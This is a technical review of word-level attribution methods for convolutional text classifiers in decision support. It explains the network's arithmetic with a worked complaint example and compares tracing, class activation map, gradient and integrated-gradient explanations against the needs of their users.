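# Explaining convolutional text classifiers in decision support: word-level attribution, its display, and tests of whether it helps users

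## How a convolutional network classifies a text, and what an explanation is for

Text classification assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a customer's complaint may be classified as urgent or routine, and a pathology report by whether it describes a cancer that belongs in a public registry. A convolutional text classifier (CNN) is a neural network that slides small pattern detectors, or filters, over the words of a text and classifies it from their strongest responses. In decision support, the predicted class goes to a person, who makes the final decision. *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* describes one such tool, which combines a CNN with an older type of classifier, the support vector machine, to rate the risk of bias in trial reports. The tool also shows reviewers the passages that most strongly support each rating.

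Showing passages is one way to explain a prediction. Most explanation methods for text classifiers similarly give each word or n-gram (a run of n consecutive words) a number for how much it counted for or against the predicted class. That number is an attribution, and the mark that shows it on the screen is a highlight. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, call fragments that count for the predicted class evidence and those that count against it counter-evidence.

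### From words to a probability

The standard design, which puts a single layer of filters on top of word vectors, goes back to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014), where it improved on the best published results in four of seven tasks. The notation below mostly follows *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018).

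**Word vectors.** The network replaces the i-th word of the text with a list of d numbers, its word vector wᵢ. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, even if their meanings are opposite. Kim used vectors of 300 numbers that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of news. With these vectors, the network reached 81.0% accuracy on movie-review sentences, compared with 76.1% when it started from random vectors. In the news vectors, the closest neighbour of "bad" was "good", but after further training on a sentiment task it was "terrible".

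A filter reads h words at a time, so the network strings together the vectors of every run of h words:

uᵢ = [wᵢ ; wᵢ₊₁ ; … ; wᵢ₊ₕ₋₁]

A text of n words contains n − h + 1 such runs.

**Filters.** Filter j is a list fⱼ of h × d learned weights. It scores an n-gram by multiplying each number in uᵢ by the matching weight and adding up the products, plus a constant bⱼ (the bias):

Fᵢⱼ = uᵢ · fⱼ + bⱼ

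The sum has a property that makes this network easier to explain than most. One can cut the filter into h slices, one for each place in the n-gram, and Jacovi and colleagues call these slices slots. The score of an n-gram is then the sum of one score per word:

Fᵢⱼ = wᵢ · fⱼ(1) + wᵢ₊₁ · fⱼ(2) + … + wᵢ₊ₕ₋₁ · fⱼ(h) + bⱼ

The same word can earn a high score in the first place and a low or negative one in the second.

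**Max-pooling.** Of all the scores that a filter gives across the text, the network keeps only the highest, and it sets that score to zero if it is negative (the function ReLU):

pⱼ = ReLU(maxᵢ Fᵢⱼ)

Kim applied ReLU before taking the maximum, which gives the same result because ReLU never reverses the order of two scores. His network had 100 filters for each of three widths (three, four and five words), so this step turned a text of any length into 300 numbers. It discarded each filter's lower scores and the position in the text of its highest score.

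**Linear layer.** Each class k has one weight Wₖⱼ for every filter. The weighted sum of the pooled scores is the raw score, or logit, of the class:

zₖ = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ pⱼ

Many versions add a constant for each class here too.

**Softmax.** The last step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

With two classes only the difference between the logits matters, and the formula shrinks to P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))).

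Training adjusts the filters and class weights together, and usually the word vectors too, until the probabilities fit a set of labelled texts. Nobody specifies what a filter should detect, and filters learn less tidy patterns than the phrase "pattern detector" suggests.

In the one-layer version, filter j adds exactly Wₖⱼ pⱼ to the logit of class k. The classifier of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni has an extra non-linear layer of 150 units between the pooled scores and the output. The effect of one filter then depends on the other filters' scores, so this product no longer gives its contribution.

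### A complaint worked through

In an invented example, a network classifies the complaint "refund was not paid" as urgent or routine. The network has two filters, each two words wide, and no biases. A real network would compute the slot scores from word vectors, but here they are given.

| Word | Filter A, first place | Filter A, second place | Filter B, first place | Filter B, second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
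| refund | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| was | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| not | 2.0 | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| paid | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.4 |

The text contains three pairs. For "refund was", filter A adds the score for "refund" in first place (0.2) to the score for "was" in second place (0.2) and gets 0.4. It scores the other two pairs the same way.

| Pair | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| refund was | 0.4 | **1.2** |
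| was not | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| not paid | **3.0** | −0.1 |

Max-pooling keeps each filter's highest score, which is 3.0 for filter A, at "not paid", and 1.2 for filter B, at "refund was". Both are positive, so ReLU changes nothing. In the linear layer, filter A has weight 1 for urgent and 0 for routine, and filter B has weight 0 for urgent and 1 for routine. The logits are therefore 3.0 for urgent and 1.2 for routine. Their difference is 1.8, so the probability of urgent is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.8)), or about 0.86.

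Filter B responds to refunds that have gone through. It would score the pair "was paid", which does not occur in this complaint, at 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0. The word "not" lowers the score sharply, so "not paid" scores −0.1 even though "paid" alone contributes 1.4. The score for "not paid" does not reach the output, because max-pooling keeps only the filter's highest score, which comes from "refund was".

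### Where such networks are still in use

*A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) presented Kim's network as a strong contender to replace the usual baselines, support vector machines and logistic regression. The CNN has since become a baseline itself. Transformers, networks that compute each word's representation from the words around it, now dominate, and BERT is the best-known of those used for classification. Large language models can also classify a text from a written instruction, but *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) argues that models of the BERT family are still more stable and efficient when the labels are fixed.

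Recent work with CNNs tends to involve specialised texts and limited computing resources. In *Towards Intelligent Legal Document Analysis*, Hossain, Das and colleagues (2026) sorted 25,000 case-law documents by how a judgment treats an earlier case, and reported 97.26% accuracy for a CNN and 97.12% for BERT. The test set was a quarter of the documents, so the gap is about nine documents, too few to rank the two models. But the CNN ran more than 13 times faster and had 5.1 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. The paper is inconsistent about the CNN's filter widths, giving them as 2, 3 and 5 in one place and 3, 4 and 5 in another.

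Results on hospital texts are similar. Jeong, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and classification of venous thromboembolism through image test reports analysis*, used 5,839 imaging reports from one hospital in Seoul. A CNN was among the best models, with an F1 score of at least 0.94. F1 combines the share of a model's positive calls that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease*, screened progress notes to help pharmacists who check the use of stomach-protecting drugs. The CNN scored 0.718, BERT 0.628 and CatBoost, a model built from decision trees, 0.727. The test set held only ten patients, so the ranking could easily change.

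Small CNNs do not always work this well. *Taxonomical modeling and classification in space hardware failure reporting* describes unsatisfactory results with them and a switch to BERT. At the Kentucky Cancer Registry, staff review pathology reports flagged by a classifier that uses self-attention, the mechanism behind transformers. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* that this architecture had outperformed CNNs.

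RobotSearch, which picks out randomised controlled trials from the medical literature, is the clearest example of a working tool. It grew out of *Machine learning for identifying Randomized Controlled Trials*, in which Marshall, Noel‐Storr and colleagues (2018) compared support vector machines, CNNs and combinations of the two. *Trends in Adaptive Design Methods in Dialysis Clinical Trials* describes RobotSearch as such a combination. In *Artificial intelligence for the science of evidence synthesis*, Ruan, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested it against four large language models on 500 trial reports and 500 other papers. RobotSearch missed 6.4% of the trials, fewer than any of the language models; the worst of them, Gemini 1.5, missed 13.0%. But RobotSearch wrongly kept 22.2% of the other papers, compared with 2.8% to 3.8% for the language models. Those language models were of an earlier generation,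 so RobotSearch would probably compare less well with current ones.

CNNs are also used where no end user sees them. *Minerva* (2026), a project on language models for cyber threat intelligence, uses a CNN of Kim's design to separate good model responses from bad ones, with an accuracy of 0.826.

The studies show that CNNs remain competitive on some narrow tasks and need little computation to run, but they are thin evidence of everyday use because they don't measure how many organisations rely on one. The better reason to study explanations on this network is that its arithmetic is simple enough to use for checking whether they are correct.

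### Who needs an explanation, and what it has to achieve

A decision-maker, such as a clerk who handles complaints, has little time and wants to know whether to follow the classifier's prediction on the text at hand. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe the situation in which this need is most pressing, when the classifier has low confidence and passes the case to a human with evidence for and against its prediction.

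A developer works with thousands of texts and can inspect the model's internals. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish prediction interpretability, which concerns how a model arrived at one output, from model interpretability, which concerns what it has learned overall. The developer needs model interpretability, which the clerk can usually do without, because one odd highlight may be an accident, while a filter that responds to the same irrelevant phrase in hundreds of complaints is a fault to repair.

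Explanations also serve the auditor, who neither built the classifier nor works with it but has to judge whether an organisation may rely on it. *Transparency and accountability in AI decision support* (2020), which proposes a CNN with built-in visual explanations, gives two motives for explaining such networks: users hesitate to trust a black box with crucial tasks, and regulation increasingly makes explanations compulsory. The first motive concerns the clerk and the second mostly concerns the auditor, and the two can conflict. A highlight that agrees with common sense will reassure a clerk even if it had little to do with the prediction, in which case the auditor would be better off without it.

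It helps to keep three questions about an explanation separate. The first is whether it is faithful, meaning that the attribution reflects what the model actually used. In principle, a researcher can answer this without involving users. The second is whether people can read it, meaning that they can tell from the highlights which class the words count for and recognise the words as reasons. An attribution's plausibility is the degree to which it matches what a person would consider good reasons. The third is whether the explanation is useful, meaning that people decide better with the highlights than with the prediction alone. This depends on whether they follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong, and only an experiment with people can settle it.

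Plausibility is easily mistaken for faithfulness, and some evaluations have scored attributions by comparing them with words that human experts had marked. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni object that a mismatch can arise not only because the explanation method is poor, but also because the model is inaccurate or reaches its predictions differently from how people would. Jiang and colleagues provide an example, although from their CatBoost model and not from the CNN. "Meniscus injury" was among the ten terms that weighed most in the model's predictions. A knee injury has at best an indirect link to the guideline's grounds for protecting the stomach, and Jiang and colleagues themselves mark the term as a possible artifact. The term is a weak justification for a pharmacist, but it may be the most valuable entry in the list for a developer, because it suggests that the model picked up a quirk of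 its 46 training patients.

An explanation can be faithful to the network and still be of little use to the clerk. Suppose that, for the complaint discussed earlier, the screen marks both winning pairs, "not paid" as evidence for urgent and "refund was" as evidence against it. The marks are faithful because only the scores of these two pairs entered the linear layer. But no one would give "refund was" as a reason to call a complaint routine, so the clerk can do little with it and might reasonably conclude that the software is broken.

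So the designers drop the counter-evidence and mark only "not paid". The explanation is now less complete but easy to read, and it shows the pair that contributed most to the prediction. Then another customer, whom the company had asked about a suspected duplicate payment, writes "refund was not paid twice". Nothing is owed and the message is routine. If "twice" scores zero everywhere, the new pair "paid twice" gets 0.3 from filter A and 0 from filter B. Neither score exceeds that filter's existing maximum, so the network again returns urgent with a probability of 0.86. The explanation highlights "not paid", which drove the prediction and which most people would accept as a sign of urgency. It therefore gives a hurried clerk more reason to follow the wrong advice than the label alone would.

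## Tracing a prediction back to n-grams through the filters

Max-pooling makes it easy to find the n-grams behind a prediction, because a program only has to record where each filter's maximum occurred. For the complaint "refund was not paid", the program would list "not paid" for filter A and "refund was" for filter B.

In a network with a single linear layer, the program can also divide these n-grams among their words without any approximation, because an n-gram's score is a sum of slot scores and a logit is a weighted sum of n-gram scores. With two classes, the word at position t receives

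aₜ = Σⱼ (W₁ⱼ − W₂ⱼ) sₜⱼ

Here sₜⱼ is the word's slot score in the n-gram that filter j kept. It is zero if the word lies outside that n-gram, or if ReLU set the filter's score to zero.

In the complaint, filter A contributes only to the urgent logit, so "not" gets +2.0 and "paid" gets +1.0. Filter B contributes only to the routine logit, so its slot scores change sign, giving "refund" −1.0 and "was" −0.2. The four numbers add up to 1.8, exactly the difference between the two logits. If the filters have biases, part of the difference comes from the biases and not from any word, and a tool must either report that part separately or spread it over the words by some rule.

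### Deliberate and accidental n-grams

Real networks have many more filters. Kim's has 300, and each keeps its highest-scoring n-gram even when that score is low, so a full list of pooled n-grams is long and noisy. Jacovi and colleagues call an n-gram deliberate if it was kept because its filter scored it highly, and accidental if it was kept only because nothing else in the text scored higher. They separate the two by looking for a threshold for each filter.

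They first assign the filter to the class for which it has the largest weight. Then they run the network on many texts and note, for each text, the filter's pooled score and whether the network predicted the filter's class. The purity of a threshold t is the share of matches among the texts that reach it:

purity(t) = (texts with pⱼ ≥ t in which the network predicted the filter's class) / (all texts with pⱼ ≥ t)

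The filter's threshold is the lowest t at which purity is high enough, and a value of 0.75 worked well in their experiments.

Suppose that filter B's pooled scores on eight other complaints are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.3, and that the network classified as routine the complaints scoring 0.9, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.3. At a threshold of 1.2, three of the five complaints that score at least 1.2 are routine, a purity of 0.6. At 1.3, three of four are routine, a purity of 0.75. Filter B's threshold is therefore 1.3, and "refund was", which scores 1.2, falls below it and is accidental. The explanation omits it, so the clerk doesn't see a meaningless highlight.

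Jacovi and colleagues tested the idea by changing the network to set any pooled score below its filter's threshold to zero. On 10,000 short movie reviews, thresholds with a purity of 0.75 removed about 44% of the pooled scores, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its scores without harming the results. Results were similar for reviews of electronic products.

The experiment shows that the network can do without the accidental n-grams on average, but they can still affect the prediction for a particular text. In the complaint, the 1.2 from filter B entered the logits, and without it the probability of urgent would be 0.95 instead of 0.86. A tool that shows the shortened explanation beside the original probability is therefore combining the output of one network with the explanation of another. The tool can avoid this by using the thresholded network for the predictions too,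 since it is about as accurate.

Purity also depends on how common each class is. The reviews in these experiments were evenly split between positive and negative. If a network classifies 80% of complaints as routine, a filter for the routine class has a purity of 0.8 before a threshold is set, and no n-grams are discarded, even if the filter is useless. Jacovi and colleagues advise choosing the purity level anew for each model and dataset. They add that with more filters, each one agrees less often with the final prediction, so the same purity level discards more n-grams.

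### What one filter detects

The words that score highest in each slot of a filter are a misleading guide to what the filter has learned. In the network for electronics reviews, one filter's highest-scoring n-gram in the data was "poorly designed junk", at 7.31. Combining the best word for each slot gives "poorly displaying landfill", an unrealistic phrase that scores 10.28. On average over the filters, the best real n-gram scored 30% less than the best possible one. Many of the top words for a slot never appear in a high-scoring n-gram, and because such words rarely get through max-pooling, training does little to correct their scores. Jacovi and colleagues point out that someone could exploit the gap between real and possible scores by inserting a few odd n-grams into a text to push the filters beyond their usual range.

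They instead take the real n-grams that pass a filter's threshold and cluster them by their slot scores, using mean shift, which does not need the number of clusters in advance. One filter for positive restaurant and business reviews had two clusters. The larger, with 83% of the n-grams, contained phrases such as "was super intriguing", in which the last word contributed most of the score. The other 17% were phrases such as "go wrong when", in which the first two words contributed most. "Go wrong" counts as positive because reviewers nearly always write that you can't go wrong with something. A highlight on "go wrong when" would be faithful to the network, but the user would need to see the "can't" just outside the three-word window to understand it.

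Marzban and Crick (2021), in *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data*, gave every word in the vocabulary a single importance score, without using slots or n-grams. They multiplied the numbers in each word's vector by the filter weights and added up the absolute values of the products. A new network trained on only the top 5% of words (1,169) classified movie reviews with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the full vocabulary. The scores therefore identify words that matter to the model as a whole, but they cannot explain an individual prediction. They also do not show which class a word supports, because taking absolute values removes the sign.

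In the same study, Marzban and Crick shuffled the slots within each filter, froze the shuffled filters and retrained the rest of the network. Accuracy fell by only 1.8 percentage points, which raises the question of how much the order of the slots matters. But they had first removed stop words (very common words, usually including "not"), so the texts had already lost much of what makes word order important for sentiment. I expect the order of "not" and "paid" to matter more in complaints.

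### Document influence matrices

An earlier method traces influence back from the output to the words, one layer at a time. *What Does My Classifier Learn?* (Winkler and Vogelsang, 2017) developed it for a tool that helps engineers check whether sentences in automotive specifications are binding requirements or only information. In five steps, the method produces a document influence matrix with a row for each word and a column for each class.

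1. Each class starts with the network's output for that class.
2. At the linear layer, filter j's influence on class k is that output times the weight Wₖⱼ times the pooled score pⱼ.
3. The network had joined the pooled scores of filters of different widths into one list, so the method splits the list up again.
4. At the max-pooling layer, the n-gram with the filter's highest score receives all of the filter's influence, and the other n-grams receive none.
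5. At the convolution, the method multiplies this influence by the word's slot score and adds up the results over all filters and windows.

For the complaint, if the outputs are the probabilities 0.86 and 0.14, filter A's influence on "urgent" is 0.86 × 1 × 3.0 = 2.58. In step 5, "not" gets 2.58 × 2.0 = 5.16 and "paid" gets 2.58 × 1.0 = 2.58. In the "routine" column, "refund" gets 0.17 and "was" gets 0.03.

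These numbers do not add up to a logit. The pooled score of 3.0 is the sum of the slot scores 2.0 and 1.0, and the formulas multiply the pooled score by the slot scores, so a filter's strength counts twice. The initial output then favours the predicted class further. In total, the words of filter A receive about 38 times as much as those of filter B, although the filters contributed 3.0 and 1.2 to the logits. The matrix keeps the right ratio between words within an n-gram, but it makes the evidence across n-grams look much more one-sided than it was. A clerk who sees it would have little reason to suspect a close case.

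Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, avoid the double counting. They divide each slot score by the n-gram's score before the bias is added, which gives the word's share of the n-gram, then multiply it by the n-gram's pooled score and the class weight. For "not" and the class urgent, this gives 2.0/3.0 × 3.0 × 1 = 2.0, the same as direct tracing. If a filter has a bias, the rule spreads it over the words in proportion to their shares.

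Dividing an n-gram's score, including the bias, among its words in proportion to their slot scores can inflate the word scores when the slot scores nearly cancel. With slot scores of 2.0 and −1.9 and a bias of 1.0, the n-gram scores 1.1, but the words' shares are 20 and −19, so they receive 22 and −20.9. Cheng and colleagues switch to equal shares when the sum of the slot scores is close to zero, which catches only the most extreme cases. Leaving the bias out and reporting it separately seems better.

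They also address a weakness of max-pooling on long texts, where each filter keeps only one n-gram regardless of the text's length. They classify each sentence separately and average the probabilities, giving more weight to sentences that score high for some class. Accuracy rose from 83.4% to 85.6% on a collection of newsgroup posts in 20 categories, and from 58.7% to 60.6% on medical documents. The change should also suit explanations, because each sentence has its own pooled n-grams.

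To see which words their matrices highlighted overall, Winkler and Vogelsang added up each word's influence across all test texts. The top words for requirements included "must" and "shall", as one would hope. For positive movie reviews, the list began with "that", "is" and "of". They suspect that these words often occur in positive phrases, but the summing alone may explain their rank, since many small influences can add up to a large total for a very common word.

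### Class activation maps

Class activation mapping comes from image recognition and needs a different kind of pooling. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that average each filter's responses over the whole image. A sum of averages can be taken in any order, so instead of adding up positions first and filters second, one can add up the filters at each position. In the notation for text, the map for class k at window i is

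Mₖ(i) = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ ReLU(Fᵢⱼ)

The class's logit is then the average of Mₖ(i) over all windows, plus any constant term, so the map shows exactly how much each window contributes.

Lee, Jeong and colleagues adapted the method to Kim's network in *Sentiment Classification with Word Attention based on Weakly Supervised Learning* (2017). They replaced max-pooling with average pooling and used 128 filters for each of three widths. They padded both ends of the text with blank positions so that every word falls into the same number of windows. To score a word, they averaged the map over the windows containing it at each width, then added the three averages.

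Suppose that the network for complaints kept its filters and class weights but used average pooling. With one blank at each end, there are five windows. Filter A minus filter B, after ReLU, gives the following:

| Window | Filter A | Filter B | Urgent minus routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (blank) refund | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| refund was | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| was not | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| not paid | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
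| paid (blank) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Each word lies in two windows, and the map gives it the average of their scores. "Not" gets (0.4 + 3.0)/2 = 1.70, "paid" gets (3.0 + 0.3)/2 = 1.65, "was" gets −0.20 and "refund" gets −0.35. The slot scores for "not" and "paid" differ by a factor of two, but their map scores are almost equal because the map treats all words in a window alike.

An example from Lee and colleagues shows the same blurring. In "this film is actually quite entertaining", the scores rise steadily from 0.01 for "this" to 0.35 for "entertaining", and "is" gets 0.13, presumably because it shares windows with stronger words. They trained on English reviews from IMDB and Korean reviews from the film site WATCHA. The best version reached 87.3% accuracy on IMDB, but its list of leading words in positive reviews began with "and", "is", "a" and "the", and "excellent" came eighth. As in the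 influence matrices, word frequency probably affects this ranking.

They took the argument for average pooling from Zhou and colleagues, who argue that it trains a network to find every relevant part of an object, whereas max-pooling trains it to find only the most informative part. In their tests on photographs, one network located objects with an error of 43.0% under average pooling and 45.3% under max-pooling, with nearly equal classification results. It is doubtful how far this applies to text, where two words may make a complaint urgent, whereas a dog fills a whole region of a photograph. In a text of 100 words, averaging divides the contribution of that pair by about a hundred.

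A map can be drawn without average pooling. *Combining Vagueness Detection with Deep Learning to Identify Fake News* (2021) allows either average or max-pooling, although its own classifier uses averages. With max-pooling, however, the map no longer adds up to the logit. In the original network for complaints, the map would give "was not" a score of 0.4 even though neither filter passed that pair on. The fake-news classifier has three layers of filters, each five words wide. Its map has one position for each word, but the value there depends on up to 13 words, so a highlighted word may get its score from a neighbour six places away.

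*Transparency and accountability in AI decision support* brought the technique to the journal *Decision Support Systems* in 2020. It proposes a framework called EVCT (Explaining and Visualizing Convolutional neural networks for Text information) and lists class activation mapping among its keywords. According to the abstract, EVCT performed comparably to widely used deep learning models on large real-world datasets. To support the claim that people can interpret the explanations, the abstract offers example visualisations and possible applications, but it mentions no test with users.

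### Networks with a hidden layer

The methods described so far need a fixed weight from each filter to each class. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's network has no such weights because it has an extra layer, so they had to leave the thresholds of Jacovi and colleagues out of their comparison and developed two replacements.

Grad-CAM-Text uses the gradient in place of the missing weight. The gradient is the rate at which the logit of class k changes when the pooled score of filter j changes slightly. The effect of the filter is

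Eₖⱼ = |max(∂zₖ/∂pⱼ, 0)| × pⱼ

The maximum keeps only filters that support the class, and replacing it with a minimum finds evidence against the class. The method assigns a filter's full effect to every word in its winning n-gram and adds up the effects for a word that appears in several winning n-grams. It then ranks the n-grams by the sum of their words' scores and keeps the highest-ranked ones that don't overlap.

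The model in the complaint example has no hidden layer, so the gradient is the class weight. For urgent, filter A's effect is 1 × 3.0 = 3.0 and filter B's is zero. "Not" and "paid" get 3.0 each, so the pair's total is 6.0, twice what the filter added to the logit. With a four-word filter, the total would be four times what the filter added, so the ranking is biased towards longer n-grams. The method also produces no counter-evidence here, because filter B has no weight in the urgent logit and affects the prediction only by raising the routine one. Applied to the difference between the logits, it would give "refund" and "was" 1.2 each as counter-evidence.

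In an Amazon review of a kitchen utensil, the customer complained that the handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". But the network rated the review positive, with a probability of 0.514, and Grad-CAM-Text listed "comfortably in my hand" as the first piece of evidence. The filters were at most four words wide, so the one that kept this n-gram could not also cover "didn't". Users can spot the mistake if the tool highlights the n-gram in the full sentence, but not if it shows the n-gram alone. The counter-evidence included "not what I wanted", a clear reason for a negative rating.

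The second replacement is a set of decision trees that imitate the part of the network after max-pooling. Each tree classifies a text through a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a filter's pooled score exceeds some value. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni train one tree for each class on the network's own predictions and prune it on separate data. They assign each filter to the class whose logit correlates most strongly with its pooled score. To explain a prediction, they follow the text's path down the tree and collect the n-grams whose scores exceed the value at each question. An n-gram is evidence for the prediction if its filter belongs to the predicted class, and counter-evidence otherwise.

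The trees produce short explanations, averaging 2.00 n-grams for Amazon reviews and 1.77 for abstracts of scientific papers, but they only approximate the network. For the well-trained networks, the trees' predictions agreed with the network's with an F1 of 0.85 for the reviews and 0.89 for the abstracts. When tree and network disagree, the n-grams explain a decision that the network did not make, so a tool should at least check for agreement before it displays them. The trees for reviews are also too large to serve as an overview of the model, with more than 5,500 questions and end points each, compared with 325 to 565 for the abstracts.

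A tree can leave out relevant n-grams even when its predictions match the network's. If the tree for urgent complaints tests only whether filter A's score exceeds 1.5, the explanation is "not paid" and omits "refund was" because the tree doesn't test filter B. Still, people could often guess the predicted class from the n-grams that the trees and Grad-CAM-Text selected.

### The n-grams that a negation kept from winning

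The scores for the complaint differ a good deal from method to method. They are on different scales, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Word | Direct tracing | Influence matrix, urgent | Influence matrix, routine | Class activation map | Grad-CAM-Text, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | −1.0 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.35 | 0 |
| was | −0.2 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.20 | 0 |
| not | +2.0 | 5.16 | 0 | +1.70 | 3.0 |
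| paid | +1.0 | 2.58 | 0 | +1.65 | 3.0 |

All of them treat "paid" as evidence for urgent, but the word would have supported routine if "not" had not cancelled its score in filter B. Without "not", filter B would pass on 2.0, for "was paid", instead of 1.2. So "not" raised the urgent logit through filter A and lowered the routine logit by 0.8 through filter B. The attributions include only its effect through filter A, because "not paid" did not have the highest score in filter B. Average pooling doesn't help, since ReLU turns the −0.1 for "not paid" into zero before the network takes the average.

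The omission matters because trained filters do use words this way. For one filter in the electronics network, "is extremely useful" scored 9.5. "Is not useful" scored 2.86, because "not" in the second slot contributed −3.4 while "useful" still contributed 3.96. Jacovi and colleagues call such cases negative n-grams. To find them, they start from a high-scoring n-gram and look for low-scoring ones that differ from it in few words (one word in their published examples). Some of these score low only because they lack a high-scoring word. To identify the ones that a negative word suppressed, they remove the negative slot scores and check whether the n-gram would then pass the filter's threshold.

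"Not paid" meets this test for filter B. It differs from "was paid" in one word, and without the −1.5 for "not" it would score 1.4, above the threshold of 1.3. An explanation can therefore mark it as a phrase that would have counted for routine without the "not". Of the methods here, only this one recovers the missing information, but it gives a label rather than a number that can be added to the other attributions. That number would depend on which n-gram would have won instead, and finding that out requires changing the text and running the filters again.

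## Scoring words by gradients and backward propagation

Direct tracing needs a fixed weight from each filter to each class, which a network with a hidden layer does not have. More general methods work backwards from the output, through whatever layers the network contains, to the numbers in the word vectors. Researchers developed most of these methods for images, where each input number describes part of a pixel. A word enters the network as a vector of perhaps 300 numbers, so methods for text must also combine the 300 scores into one for the word.

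In the formulas below, S is the score that the user wants to explain, here the urgent logit minus the routine logit. xₜᵢ is the i-th number in the vector for the word at position t.

### Plain gradients

The plain gradient gives each input number the score

gₜᵢ = ∂S/∂xₜᵢ

This is the same kind of gradient as in Grad-CAM-Text, but taken with respect to the word vectors instead of the pooled scores. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used such gradients to draw saliency maps of images. Computing them takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

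Applying the method to "refund was not paid" requires word vectors. The simplest vectors that fit the earlier table consist of each word's four slot scores, so "not" becomes (2.0, 0.4, −1.5, −0.5). Each filter slot then has a weight of 1 for one of the four numbers and 0 for the others.

| Word | Gradient of S | Sum of squares | Signed sum | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | (0, 0, −1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1.0 |
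| was | (0, 0, 0, −1) | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| not | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | +1 | +2.0 |
| paid | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | +1 | +1.0 |

"Was" scores as high as "not" by gradient size because, in a one-layer network, the gradient at a word is the sum of the filter slots that lie over it in the winning n-grams, each multiplied by its filter's class weight. The word's own vector does not appear in that sum. If the customer had written "received" instead of "paid" and the same positions had won, "received" would get exactly the same gradient as "paid", even if the slot score of "received" were zero.

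Another defect of the signed sum is that rotating all the word vectors and filters together changes the sum of a gradient's numbers, even though every prediction stays the same. The sum of squares is unaffected by the rotation, but it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

Plain gradients still carry some information in a real network, because a word outside every winning n-gram gets zero and a word that many filters selected tends to get a large score. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, compared squared gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method explained below, on 1,165 newsgroup posts. The two methods gave the same top word in 81.9% of the posts, the same top two words in 42.6%, and the same top four in 4.0%. A display that marks a single word would therefore usually look the same with either method,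 but one that marks a whole phrase would often differ.

### Gradient times input

The usual remedy is to multiply each gradient by the input number and add up the products:

aₜ = Σᵢ xₜᵢ gₜᵢ

In a one-layer network this multiplies the word's vector by the filter slots over it, which gives the slot scores again, so the last column of the table matches direct tracing. The method still takes one forward and one backward pass. Taking absolute values first, as Marzban and Crick did, would lose the signs.

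Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the plain gradient a local attribution, because it describes the effect of a tiny change in the input. They call gradient times input a global attribution, because it estimates what the word contributed compared with a baseline. A clerk who asks why the classifier marked a complaint as urgent wants a global attribution.

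The user also has to choose the class score S. As with Grad-CAM-Text, the urgent logit alone gives no counter-evidence here, but the difference between the logits does. Using P, the probability of urgent, as S multiplies the scores from the logit difference by P(1 − P), which is 0.12 in the complaint and 0.01 when P is 0.99. Words then seem to matter less when the prediction is more certain, so the difference between the logits is the better choice for two classes.

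### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the network's response only near the text as written, where that response may already have flattened out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, although x caused the entire change in f from its value at x = 0.

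Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input:

IGₜᵢ = (xₜᵢ − x′ₜᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xₜᵢ dα

The scores add up to S at the input minus S at the baseline, a property called completeness. A program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate it to within 5%. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to the difference in S, and to use more points if they don't.

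For text, they recommend a baseline in which every word vector is zero. No real text looks like this, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero a natural stand-in for "no information". The argument is weaker for networks that keep pre-trained vectors unchanged, because training on the task has not shortened the vectors of unimportant words. A zero baseline also gives a score of zero to any word that the network represents by zeros, as some networks do with words missing from their vocabulary. Those networks' explanations would never highlight an unfamiliar product name.

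Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a CNN of Kim's design that predicts the type of answer a question calls for. Most of the highlighted words matched familiar rules, such as "how many" indicating a numeric answer. The highlights also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, a fault a developer would want to fix.

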